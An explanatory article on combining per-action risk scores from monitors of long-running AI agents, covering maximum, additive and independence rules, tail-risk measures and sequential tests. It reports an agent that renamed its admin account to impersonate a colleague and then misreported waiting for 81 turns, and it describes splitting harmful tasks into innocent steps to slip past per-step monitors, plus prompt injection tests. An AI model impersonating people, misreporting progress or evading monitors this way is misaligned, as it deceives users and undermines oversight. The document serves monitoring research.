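# How to combine the risk of many actions in a long AI agent run

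## Per-action scores and the three basic rules

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can read files, run commands, query a database or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. Monitors for such agents usually score each step separately for how risky it looks. Risk aggregation combines these scores into one judgement of everything the agent did. The common formulas are simple, but they can produce opposite rankings of the same two agents because they are based on different assumptions about how harm occurs.

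### Agents, actions and runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, the program around the model that assembles what it reads, carries out its tool calls and keeps track of the work. An *action* is one step that touches the outside world, usually a tool call such as reading a file or sending an email. A *run*, which research papers often call a *trajectory*, is everything the agent does on one task. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, represent it as a sequence that starts with the user's request, continues with each action and the observation that followed it, and ends with the final response.

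Agent runs are now long enough that a hundred actions is not unusual. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks in a computer terminal, with a limit of three hours per task. The average task took 262.5 model calls and 94.3 minutes. Averages for individual models ranged from 78.9 calls per task for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to 836.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model call is not quite the same as an action, since some calls produce only text.

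Benchmarks for safety research tend to use much shorter runs. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 24.0 steps for its own runs, against about 9 and 5.4 for two earlier benchmarks. Some aggregation rules depend strongly on run length, so a result at nine steps may not hold at 260.

### Where the scores come from

A *per-action score* is the number a monitor or evaluator gives to the risk of a single action. A run of n actions has scores p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a riskier action.

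Monitors compute these scores in different ways. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with a language model's judgment. The rules check the tool's name, its arguments, any text that resembles personal data or a secret, and whether the target is outside the system. The language model then judges the same call in light of the work so far. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) does not use a second language model. Its scorer adds up fixed weights for yes-or-no features and limits the total to between 0 and 1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) scores a step by how many standard deviations the model's internal activations are from their average in successful runs. This score can exceed 1 and is not a probability.

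Opoku and Banahene also distinguish the score from what they call the audited label. The score is available while the agent is working, whereas the label comes later, from a human auditor, a known right answer or an automatic check, and records whether the step really failed. Everything that follows concerns scores, which are guesses.

### What a run's score is for

Yu and colleagues built a system that can stop a run in progress. The agent proposes an action, the scorer rates it, and the action goes ahead only if its score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, the run stops and a human or a sandbox takes over. Pan and colleagues instead subtract each action's risk from one budget for the whole run, so a risky early step leaves less of the budget for later ones.

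A system can also use a run's score to decide whether to accept finished work. Opoku and Banahene accept a run if its combined score is no higher than a chosen limit. Otherwise the system abstains, repeats the search for documents, tries a safer tool or calls in a person. Naagarajan and Streif try to detect failed tasks rather than harmful ones. They set their limit so that the monitor flags one good run in ten, and they recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review.

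The remaining use is comparing agents. An evaluator who has only per-action scores needs a formula to combine them. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) did not need one because it sorted each whole run into one of five outcomes, based on the record of executed tool calls and the policy in force, with model judges and human reviewers where needed. It tested 13 models over conversations averaging 14.7 turns, and the rate of unsafe completions ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3.

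All the scores are available when the formula is used to accept or compare runs, but when it is used to decide whether to stop a run, it has to give a sensible value after every action, before the total number of actions is known.

### The three rules

An *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns the per-action scores of a run into one score for the run. Three are basic.

The **maximum rule** gives the run the score of its riskiest action:

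max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Naagarajan and Streif use the maximum because "A run is only as normal as its least normal step." Other methods use it implicitly. A gate that checks every action against the same fixed threshold, like the one in *G-CARB*, lets a run finish exactly when the run's highest score stays within the threshold.

The **additive rule** takes the sum:

Σ pᵢ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Pan and colleagues score a run this way. Before each action, they also sample several possible outputs and estimate how much the action might add to the score, giving extra weight to the worst of those outputs. They then compare the estimate with the remaining budget.

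The **independence rule**, also called noisy-OR, treats each score as a probability of harm:

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here 1 − pᵢ is the chance that action i does no harm. If the actions are independent, multiplying these chances gives the probability that the whole run does no harm, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of at least one harm. Opoku and Banahene use this as their standard formula. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) applies it to an agent's installed skills, with one probability of a violation for each skill.

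A monitor can update any of the three scores while the agent works, storing only the current value. After a new action with score p, the maximum becomes the larger of its old value and p, the sum grows by p, and an independence score R becomes R + (1 − R)p, so none of the three can decrease.

### Three runs

Three example runs each contain 100 actions. In run A, one action scores 0.05 and the other 99 score 0. In run B, every action scores 0.002. In run C, ten actions score 0.01 and the rest score 0.

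| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | Riskiest to safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.01 | A, C, B |
| Additive | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | B, C, A |
| Independence | 0.05 | about 0.181 | about 0.096 | B, C, A |

The independence score is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ for run B and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ for run C. The maximum rule ranks the three runs in the opposite order from the other two rules, so run A is the worst by its highest score and the best by its total.

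The reversal changes which runs an operator stops. If the operator uses the maximum rule and stops any run whose score passes 0.03, run A stops at its one risky action, while runs B and C finish. If the operator instead uses the additive rule with a limit of 0.075, run A finishes, run B stops at its 38th action, and run C stops at the eighth of its ten scored actions. Under the independence rule with the same limit, run C stops at the same point and run B stops one action later.

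The additive and independence rules give similar scores here because the totals are small, but they diverge as a run gets longer. In general, the independence score lies between the maximum and the sum. If run B continued to 500 actions at the same score per action, its maximum would still be 0.002, its independence score would be about 0.632 and its sum would be 1. At 1,000 actions the sum would be 2, which cannot be a probability.

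Some designers remove the effect of run length by averaging. Opoku and Banahene offer a weighted sum as an alternative to their standard formula, but its weights must add up to 1, so it is an average. With equal weights, runs A, B and C score 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.001. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* notes that many small risks can push the independence score towards 1, and corrects for this with a geometric mean weighted by how often the agent uses each skill. With equal weights, the same correction would lower run B's score from 0.181 to 0.002.

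An average describes the typical action, which can be far from describing the whole run. One harmful action among a hundred is a rate of 1% per action, even if the harm was complete. Yu and colleagues tested this on logged runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by a tool may contain planted instructions. They set a gate to keep the rate of harm per executed action below a target. At three of the four settings they display, the share of runs with harm (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%) was the same as with no gate.

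### What a rule takes for granted

Each rule assumes something different about how harm arises. The maximum rule assumes that harm comes from one bad action and that the rest of the run doesn't affect it. The additive rule assumes that harm accumulates, so that ten small contributions equal one that is ten times the size, as with records disclosed or money spent. The independence rule assumes that each action has its own chance of causing harm, that one harmful outcome is enough for the run to count as harmful, and that the outcome of one action doesn't affect the next.

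Run B's scores could arise in two ways. The run could be a hundred lookups in a hundred different customer files, each with a 0.002 chance of exposing something. Or it could be a hundred routine commands, each scored at 0.002 because of the same faint doubt about whether somebody has hijacked the agent, in which case later commands repeat the doubt without adding to it. The scores are the same in both cases, so the operator has to know something about the task and the monitor to tell them apart.

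### Harm that no single action shows

All three rules depend only on the per-action scores. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. Reading the certificate, writing a note and sending a note may each be part of the job. If a monitor scores each action alone and gives each a 0, the maximum, the sum and the independence score are all 0, and the leak goes through under every rule.

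*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* calls the harm in such cases "sequentially contextual", meaning that it is recognisable only from several actions combined. An attacker can cause it deliberately by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 test cases built on that pattern.

This also happens without an attacker. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run's 98 actions made only two changes outside the agent, the renamed account and the misdirected message. A monitor might well have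 given the renaming a high score, but the waiting looks harmless unless one knows where the message went.

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, measured how much scoring steps one at a time misses. They collected runs in which every step uses legitimate tools but the agent drifts away from the task the user authorised, for example by copying data out or deleting logs. They tested nine single-step measures with each of three evaluator models, and rated them by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random bad run above a random good one (0.5 is guessing). The best of the 27 combinations reached 0.735. They then had a language model score the runs on whether the agent kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence, and AUROC rose to between 0.975 and 0.989, depending on the evaluator.

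The second method's improvement came from judging each step against the task and the rest of the run. It cannot have come from a more elaborate way of combining scores, because the method still reduced each run to its single most deviant step. He and colleagues did this on completed runs, which is easier than doing it live, when the monitor has only the actions so far.

Yu and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for a live monitor: if a harmful history and a harmless one produce the same scores, a gate has to stop both equally often. Their remedy is to give the scorer more context. When the agent proposes to send something out, the scorer receives the proposal together with the earlier records that connect it to a private source. In the certificate example, the scorer then reads the certificate along with the email, which gives the three rules a useful score to combine.

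## Deciding what a risk score measures

Suppose a monitor gives a risk score of 0.3 to an agent paying an invoice. The score could be an expected loss in thousands of dollars, a 30% chance that the payment is fraudulent, or the grade "moderate" written as a number. It could also reflect a suspicion that someone has hijacked the agent, based partly on this payment. Each reading calls for a different way of combining the score with the scores of other actions.

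| What the score measures | Example | How to combine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | Dollars lost, records exposed | Add |
| Probability of a harmful event | Chance that an email leaks a secret | Laws of probability |
| Severity grade | Low, medium, high, critical | Take the highest |
| Evidence about a common cause | How much likelier the action is from a hijacked agent | Multiply |

A *common cause* is one hidden fact, such as a hijacked agent, that makes many actions risky together.

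### Amounts of harm

Amounts of harm can be added, as long as the monitor doesn't count the same harm twice. Losses of $200 and $300 make a loss of $500. But if an agent exposes the same 50 customer records in two emails, it has exposed only 50 records, so the second email should score 0.

A monitor usually scores an action before anyone knows the outcome, so the score is an expected amount, the average over all the ways the action could turn out. Expected amounts add too. If Xᵢ is the harm from action i, then

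E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[Xₙ]

This is true no matter how the actions depend on each other. In every possible outcome, the total harm is the sum of the separate harms, so the average total is the sum of the averages.

For example, take a run of 100 actions, each with a 0.001 chance of exposing 1,000 new records. Each action has an expected harm of 1 record, so the run has an expected harm of 100 records, whether or not the leaks are independent. If they are independent, about 9.5% of runs leak something, usually 1,000 records. If they all depend on whether one password has been stolen, 999 runs in 1,000 leak nothing and the remaining run exposes 100,000 records.

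This also gives a meaning to sums of probabilities that exceed 1. If each harmful event counts as 1, the sum is the expected number of harmful events. A run of 1,000 actions, each with a 0.002 probability of causing a harmful event, has a sum of 2, which means it causes two harmful events on average.

Estimating the expected harm of one action can be harder than adding the estimates up. One shortcut is to multiply the average chance of a failure by the average size of the loss. This underestimates the harm when the two rise together, as they would if a hijacked agent were more likely to send money and also tended to send more of it. In a worked example in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the true expected loss is 2.1 times the shortcut's estimate.

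### Rare disasters

An average can give a rare large loss and a frequent small one the same score. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence. They preferred to define it as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. An analyst can use this list to plot how likely the damage is to exceed any given level.

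The average loss can be a very poor guide to the far end of that curve. In the worked example from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, the 99.9th-percentile loss per episode is 210 times the average. Attackers triggered 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%.

Two measures from finance summarise the bad end of the curve in one number. *Value-at-risk* at level α, or VaR, is the smallest loss that a run stays within with probability at least 1 − α:

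VaR_α(L) = the smallest q for which Pr(L ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

*Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction α of runs. It equals the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α.

Suppose agent D loses $100 on every run, while agent E loses $1 million on one run in 10,000 and nothing on the others. Both have an expected loss of $100. At α = 0.01, D has a VaR of $100 and E has a VaR of $0, because E's losses are rarer than the 1% that VaR ignores. CVaR ranks E as riskier, with a value of $10,000 compared with $100 for D.

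The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) replaces VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, in banks' internal models of trading risk because VaR did not measure extreme losses well enough. For agents, Pan and colleagues use a more general version called a spectral risk measure, which averages over all of a run's possible total costs, giving more weight to worse outcomes.

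Expected harm can be added across actions, but adding the actions' CVaRs gives only an upper limit on the CVaR of their total harm. The sum equals the total's CVaR only if the actions have their worst outcomes together. Adding VaRs does not give an upper limit, because the VaR of the total can be larger than the sum of the separate VaRs.

### Tail risk in a chain of agents

Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, apply both measures to jobs that pass from one specialised agent to the next. The loss for the whole chain is the largest loss from any one agent's part of the work. When a drone flies through several rooms, for example, the loss in each room is the negative of the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle, so its closest approach in any room determines the loss for the flight. They contrast this with costs, which add up along the chain.

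A designer therefore chooses an aggregation rule, which combines the losses within one run into a single loss for that run, and separately chooses VaR or CVaR to summarise the losses of many runs.

Shabadi and Alur want the chain with the lowest VaR, but the number of chains can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Their algorithm divides α among the agents in a chain. For each agent, it finds the loss that the agent exceeds with probability at most its share of α, and it reports the largest of these losses. By the union bound (the chance of at least one event is at most the sum of the events' chances), the chain exceeds the reported loss with probability at most α, apart from sampling error. The algorithm builds chains one agent at a time and keeps the best partial chain for each amount of α assigned so far.

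The shares can be very unequal. In a navigation task with eight agents and α = 0.1, one agent received 0.023 and another received nothing. On every benchmark, the algorithm chose the same chain as an exhaustive search, and its estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the intended quantile. The agents were controllers trained by reinforcement learning on tasks resembling video games, so this is not a test on language models.

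The estimates are tight when the agents' losses are independent. In a simulation with correlated losses, they stayed reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but failed at 1. If ten identical agents always fail together, giving each a tenth of α makes its limit ten times stricter than necessary. This is overly cautious and could lead an operator to reject a safe chain.

### Probabilities and severity grades

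If a score is the probability of a harmful event, the right formula for combining scores depends on how the events are related. Suppose two actions each have a 0.1 chance of leaking a secret. The chance of at least one leak is 0.1 if the leaks always happen together, 0.19 if they are independent and 0.2 if they never happen together. The maximum, independence and additive rules give these three answers, in that order, so each rule is exactly right in one case.

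Severity grades contain less information. "High" is worse than "medium", but the grades don't specify how many medium actions are as bad as a high one. Converting the grades to numbers hides this. If low, medium, high and critical become 1, 2, 3 and 4, a run with three medium actions has a sum of 6 and a run with one critical action has a sum of 4. If the numbers are 1, 2, 10 and 100 instead, the sums are 6 and 100, so the ranking of the runs reverses even though the order of the grades is the same.

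The maximum rule ranks the critical run as worse under both sets of numbers, and under any others that keep the order. Rankings based on the sum or the average can change with the numbers chosen. However, the maximum rule gives one medium action and fifty medium actions the same score. An operator who cares about the difference can report how many actions received each grade, which requires no arithmetic on the grades. To add the grades, the operator would first have to decide what each is worth in dollars, records or some other unit.

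### Evidence about a common cause

A score can also be evidence of something the monitor cannot observe directly. Suppose attackers hijack one run in 1,000, and a monitor sees ten actions that are each three times as likely to come from a hijacked agent as from a normal one. Each action has a *likelihood ratio* of 3, so by Bayes' theorem, seeing it multiplies the odds of a hijack by 3.

The odds start at 0.001 to 0.999. One action raises them to about 0.003 to 1, a probability of about 0.003. A monitor that judges every action alone starts again from a probability of 0.001 each time and produces ten scores of about 0.003. Their maximum is about 0.003, and their sum is about 0.03.

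A monitor that evaluates the actions together multiplies the starting odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which gives odds of about 59 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

| Actions seen | Sum of separate judgements | Judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.021 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.98 |

The union bound still holds even though 0.98 is far more than 0.03, because it compares only probabilities that rest on the same information. Each of the ten separate scores is the probability of a hijack given one action, while 0.98 is the probability given all ten. If the monitor rescored each action using the full record, every score would be 0.98 and their sum would be 9.8, well above the probability of a hijack.

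Kaplan and Garrick make a similar point with a man who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would say that reaching in is safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would disagree. A monitor that judges each action alone similarly lacks the information in the other nine actions.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one measures the evidence its action adds to the earlier ones. If an agent tries the same failed command ten times, the first attempt might have a ratio of 3, but a normal agent would probably retry too, so the repeats would have ratios near 1 and the probability would stay near 0.003. The same is true of the hundred routine commands that all raise the same faint doubt. The additive rule overstates the risk in these cases, but greatly understates it when the ten clues are independent.

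An action can also be evidence that an agent has not been hijacked. Suppose 30% of a hijacked agent's actions are suspicious, against 10% of a normal agent's. A suspicious action then has a ratio of 3, and any other action has a ratio of 70/90, or about 0.78, so between four and five ordinary actions cancel one suspicious one. Ordinary actions can't offset suspicious ones under any of the three basic rules, because their scores never fall.

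### Sequential tests

Multiplying many ratios produces very large or very small numbers, so statisticians usually add their logarithms. In the example, a typical normal run of 100 actions has 10 suspicious actions and 90 ordinary ones, and its log-likelihood ratios add up to about −11.6. A typical hijacked run has 30 suspicious actions and 70 ordinary ones, and its total is about +15.4. If the monitor instead adds the probabilities from judging each action alone, the normal run scores 0.10 and the hijacked run scores 0.14.

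Abraham Wald turned this sum into a test in the 1940s. The tester updates the sum after every observation, reports a detection if it rises above an upper limit, clears the subject if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise keeps watching. Flagging at most about 1% of normal runs and missing at most about 10% of hijacked ones requires limits of roughly 90 and 0.1 on the ratio itself. In the example, ten ordinary actions at the start would clear the run, so the test would miss an attacker who waited that long.

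Newer tests have no lower limit. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods whose error guarantee holds even if you check constantly and stop at any moment for any reason. The paper explains these methods through betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent is normal, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. After each action, the gambler's money equals the likelihood ratio so far.

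In the example, a normal agent multiplies the money by 3 with probability 0.1 and by 70/90 with probability 0.9. The average multiplier is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, so the gambler expects no profit. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever becoming rich:

Pr(the ratio ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A monitor that raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 100 will therefore flag at most 1% of normal runs, however long they are. Five suspicious actions in a row give a ratio of 243, which triggers the alarm. The probability of a hijack is then still only 0.20, because hijacks are rare.

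These calculations use the probability that a normal agent takes each kind of action, given what it has already done, and the same probability for a hijacked agent. The false-alarm guarantee depends only on the normal agent's probabilities, so a poor guess about the hijacked agent slows detection but doesn't weaken the guarantee. An operator who doesn't know how hijacked agents behave can estimate their probabilities from the run so far, or can average the ratios for several kinds of attack. Ramdas and colleagues warn against any guess that gives some action a probability of zero. If the agent takes that action, the ratio falls to zero and no later evidence can raise it.

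They also show that multiplying ratios from different sources can break the guarantee when the ratios are closely related, as they may be when two monitors read the same actions. A weighted average of the ratios always keeps the guarantee, provided that the operator fixes the weights before seeing the data.

An operator can learn the likelihood ratio from past runs. A few hundred labelled runs were enough in *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), which starts with the scores of a verifier, a model that rates an agent's progress after each step. The method trains a simple classifier to predict from the scores so far whether the run will fail. Dividing the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of failure gives the ratio.

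But the ratio is only estimated, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate. In Sadhuka and colleagues' main comparison, a variant of the 1/α limit flagged too many successful runs on two of three datasets. They therefore set the limit from the highest ratios seen in successful runs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. Their method caught 78% of the failed runs, with a false-alarm rate of 31%. A limit set the same way on the verifier's own score caught 36% of them.

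In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage. On mathematics problems, a single fixed limit on the verifier's score performed about as well as two versions of *E-valuator* and raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. On conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, one of the sequential tests caught the most.

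The two groups used different verifiers, which may explain much of their disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues also measure delay only over the bad runs that a monitor catches, so a monitor that misses the hard cases can look faster. In both studies, the verifier reads the whole run up to the current step, so its latest score already combines the earlier evidence, and summing its scores would count the early actions repeatedly. If the verifier is good enough, a sequential test adds little.

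Neither study tested for hijacked agents. Sadhuka and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers, and they mention detecting harmful runs as a future use. To learn the ratio for hijacks, an operator would need labelled examples of hijacked runs and might have to stage some.

### Mixed scores in FinHarness

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, built a monitor for agents that do financial work, and its scoring mixes several kinds of measurement. It rates each user request with the formula

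q = max(0.4Q₁ + 0.3Q₂ + 0.3Q₃, Q₄, Q₅)

Q₁ depends on the type of action requested. Its values are 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80, rising from reading data through recommending and writing to overriding. Q₂ is 0.40 if the amount is above 100,000 yuan, and Q₃ is 0.40 if the request involves a risky product. Q₄ is 0.85 for coercion or urgency, and Q₅ is 0.85 for wording typical of an injected instruction. So Q₁ measures severity and Q₂ crudely measures an amount, while Q₄ and Q₅ are evidence of an attack.

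Jia and colleagues call the numbers "manually specified severity priors, not fitted parameters" and say that they express only an order. But the weighted sum also depends on their sizes. A request to override something scores 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32. A request to write data involving a large amount scores 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.34, which is slightly worse. Lowering the value for writing from 0.55 to 0.40 would keep all the grades in the same order, but the second request would then score 0.28 and rank as less risky than the first.

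The monitor gives each tool call the highest of three scores, which are the call's own score, the latest request's score, and a discounted score from earlier requests. It then adds the last five results. If the total is above 1.0, a stronger language model judges the call. Otherwise, a cheaper one does.

Summing the scores can catch risk that is spread across several steps. Jia and colleagues describe an invoice fraud in which each of the five steps scores 0.22. No step looks serious, but the total reaches 1.10, which triggers the stronger judge. However, if the first call of a run scores 0.85 because the request contains an injected instruction, the total is only 0.85 and the cheaper judge handles it.

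Harmless work can reach the same total as the fraud. A request to write data scores 0.22 by itself, and every tool call made in response to it inherits at least that score. Five simple lookups made in response to one such request would therefore total 1.10, because the sum counts the request's score five times. Two authorised write calls at 0.55 each would also total 1.10.

In the tests, the stronger judge received 20.3% of the tool calls in legitimate cases and 19.8% in attacks. The total evidently reflected the kind of work the agent was doing and was almost no help in detecting attacks. This did limited damage because the total only determines which judge reviews a call. The cheaper judge also receives the list of warning signs present, and it made 19 of the 26 outright blocks in the attack cases. The full system reduced successful attacks from 38.3% to 15.0% of 107 cases. Sending every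 call to the stronger judge reduced them to 8.4% but required 646 calls to that judge instead of 138.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, measures an action's impact separately from the evidence of an attack. It does so because an authorised deletion can have a large impact without suggesting that anyone has compromised the agent.

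## Estimating the chance of at least one harm

An operator who treats each score as a probability often wants to know the chance that the run causes any harm. If pᵢ is the chance that action i causes harm, the values of pᵢ set upper and lower limits on the chance for the whole run. Where the chance falls between those limits depends on how the harms are related.

### Upper and lower bounds

For any run,

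max pᵢ ≤ Pr(at least one harm) ≤ min(1, Σ pᵢ)

The lower bound holds because whenever action i causes harm, the run contains at least one harm. The chance of at least one harm therefore can't be smaller than any single pᵢ, including the largest.

For the upper bound, let N be the number of harmful actions in the run. The expected value of N is Σ pᵢ, because expected values add whether or not the actions are independent. If we count every run with two or more harms as having one, the expected value cannot rise, and it becomes the chance of at least one harm. That chance is therefore at most Σ pᵢ. This result is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. The bound is capped at 1 because no probability can be larger.

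If we know only each action's chance of harm, pᵢ, the tightest bounds on the chance of at least one harm are the largest pᵢ and the sum of all the pᵢ, capped at 1. To see that both bounds can be reached, imagine a pointer that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, where action i causes harm if the pointer stops in a stretch of length pᵢ. If every stretch starts at 0, the longest contains all the others. The harms are then *nested*, meaning that an action causes harm only if the riskiest one does too, and the chance of at least one harm equals the largest pᵢ. If the stretches lie end to end, the harms are *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no run has two of them, and the chance equals the sum. When the sum is above 1, some stretches must overlap, but together they can still cover the whole scale, which makes harm certain.

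The independence score always lies between the two bounds, as Opoku and Banahene prove. The product Π(1 − pᵢ) can't be larger than any of its factors, so 1 minus the product is at least as large as every pᵢ. The upper half is the union bound again. Expanding the product shows how far the score falls below the sum:

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − (sum of pᵢpⱼ over all pairs) + …

If many small scores add up to 0.1, their sum is only about 0.005 higher than the independence score, which is the chance of at least one harm if the harms are independent. If they add up to 1, the sum is about 0.37 higher. The true chance is lower than the independence score when harms tend to occur together and higher when they tend to exclude each other.

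### One hundred actions at 1%

Suppose a monitor gives each of 100 actions a score of 0.01. The chance of at least one harm is then between 0.01 and 1, and three ordinary tasks show that it can be at either end of this range or in between.

In the first task, an agent saves 100 reports to a shared folder. There is a 1% chance that somebody has left the folder open to the public. If so, all 100 reports leak. Otherwise, none do. The folder's setting is a common cause of all the leaks, so the chance of at least one leak is 1%.

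In the second case, an agent sends 100 emails and looks up each address separately, with a 1% chance of picking the wrong person each time. The errors are independent, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

In the third, an agent pays 100 suppliers. Auditors know that exactly one of the accounts belongs to a fraudster, but not which one. Each payment has a 1% chance of going to the fraudster, and the agent is certain to pay the fraudster if it makes all 100 payments.

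| Task | Relation between harms | Chance of at least one | Average number of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving reports | Nested | 1% | 1 |
| Sending emails | Independent | about 63% | 1 |
| Paying suppliers | Mutually exclusive | 100% | 1 |

The sum of the scores is 1 each time, which matches the average number of harms in every row.

Real runs usually mix these cases. If half of each report's 1% came from the folder's setting and half from mistakes specific to that report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. An operator who can identify the common causes can group the actions by cause. Suppose the 100 reports go to four folders, and each folder has its own independent 1% chance of being public. The maximum rule gives a 1% risk for each folder, and combining the four folders with the independence rule gives 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.

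### Hazards

A *hazard* is the probability that an action causes the first harm, given everything that has happened so far. Let hₜ be the hazard of action t when none of the earlier actions has caused harm. To finish safely, a run has to get past the first action, then past the second having got past the first, and so on. By the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities,

Pr(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

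This formula has the same form as the independence rule, but it is exact for any kind of dependence because each hazard is conditional on the earlier actions.

For the emails, every hazard is 0.01. For the reports, the first hazard is 0.01 and the other 99 are 0, because if the first report didn't leak, the folder is private. The formula gives 1%. For the suppliers, the first payment has a hazard of 1/100. If it was safe, the fraudster is one of the remaining 99, so the next hazard is 1/99, and the last is 1. That makes the last factor in the product 0, so the formula gives 100%.

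A monitor using this formula should estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, assuming nothing has gone wrong yet. It doesn't need to know whether anything has. For the second report, the estimate is 0 because it wouldn't leak if the first report didn't, and this holds even if nobody has checked whether the first one leaked.

### Hazards that depend on what the agent finds

Hazards often depend on events that nobody can predict before the run. Suppose the agent finds an administrator password at the start of half of all runs, and each of its next ten actions then has a hazard of 0.1. In the other half, the hazard is 0 throughout.

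The average hazard at the start is 0.05, and using that value for all ten actions gives a 40% chance of harm. The true chance is 33%, because the half of runs that have the password have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and the other half have none. Keeping the average fixed overstates the chance because runs with the password are more likely to have caused harm already, so they make up a shrinking share of the runs that are still safe. Among the safe runs, the average hazard falls from 0.05 at the first action to about 0.028 at the tenth, and using these falling values gives 33%.

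In general, an operator can add up the hazards along each possible history, stopping at the first harm, and then average the totals over all histories:

Pr(at least one harm) = E[sum of hₜ up to and including the first harm]

*Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (Frey, Steiner and How, 2020) derives a formula of this kind for robots that receive new sensor readings as they move. Each term depends on the readings so far and on the robot having been safe until then. The formula averages over the readings the robot might receive.

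The same effect can mislead someone measuring hazards from data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. Success rates would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the hazard declines as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curves can't support this conclusion either. If each task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the combined curve looks as if hazards fall. Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and fitted a standard survival curve whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and lower for a falling one. The fitted value was 0.532.

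Running the same tasks repeatedly shows how much tasks differ. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed would be the square of the success rate. In data from METR, a group that measures how long a task agents can complete, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. These figures concern failed tasks, but harms could follow the same pattern. If harm becomes rarer late in long runs, that may only mean that the dangerous runs have already caused harm.

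### Dividing the same path into more pieces

Robot planners estimate the chance that a robot will hit something along a path. They commonly estimate the chance of a collision at each of several points on the path, called waypoints, and combine the estimates with the additive or the independence rule. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) showed that the result under either rule depends on how many waypoints the planner chooses.

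The proof starts from the uncertainty in the robot's exact position, which gives every point on the path a collision probability of at least some small ε. With k waypoints, the sum is at least kε and the independence score is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. As k increases, the sum grows without limit and the independence score approaches 1, even though the path and its true risk stay the same.

If a robot would collide at one waypoint, it would usually also collide at another a centimetre away, so both rules count the same collision twice. With fewer waypoints, the rules can miss collisions that happen between them. On one set of simulated obstacles, the true collision probability was 1.0%, but the additive rule gave 22.7% and the independence rule gave 20.4%. A method that estimated the risk at each waypoint given no collision at the previous one, which is an approximate hazard, gave 2.0%.

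For a fixed set of waypoints, the sum at least errs toward overestimating the risk. Janson and colleagues also note that such scores can help compare paths even when they are far from the true probabilities.

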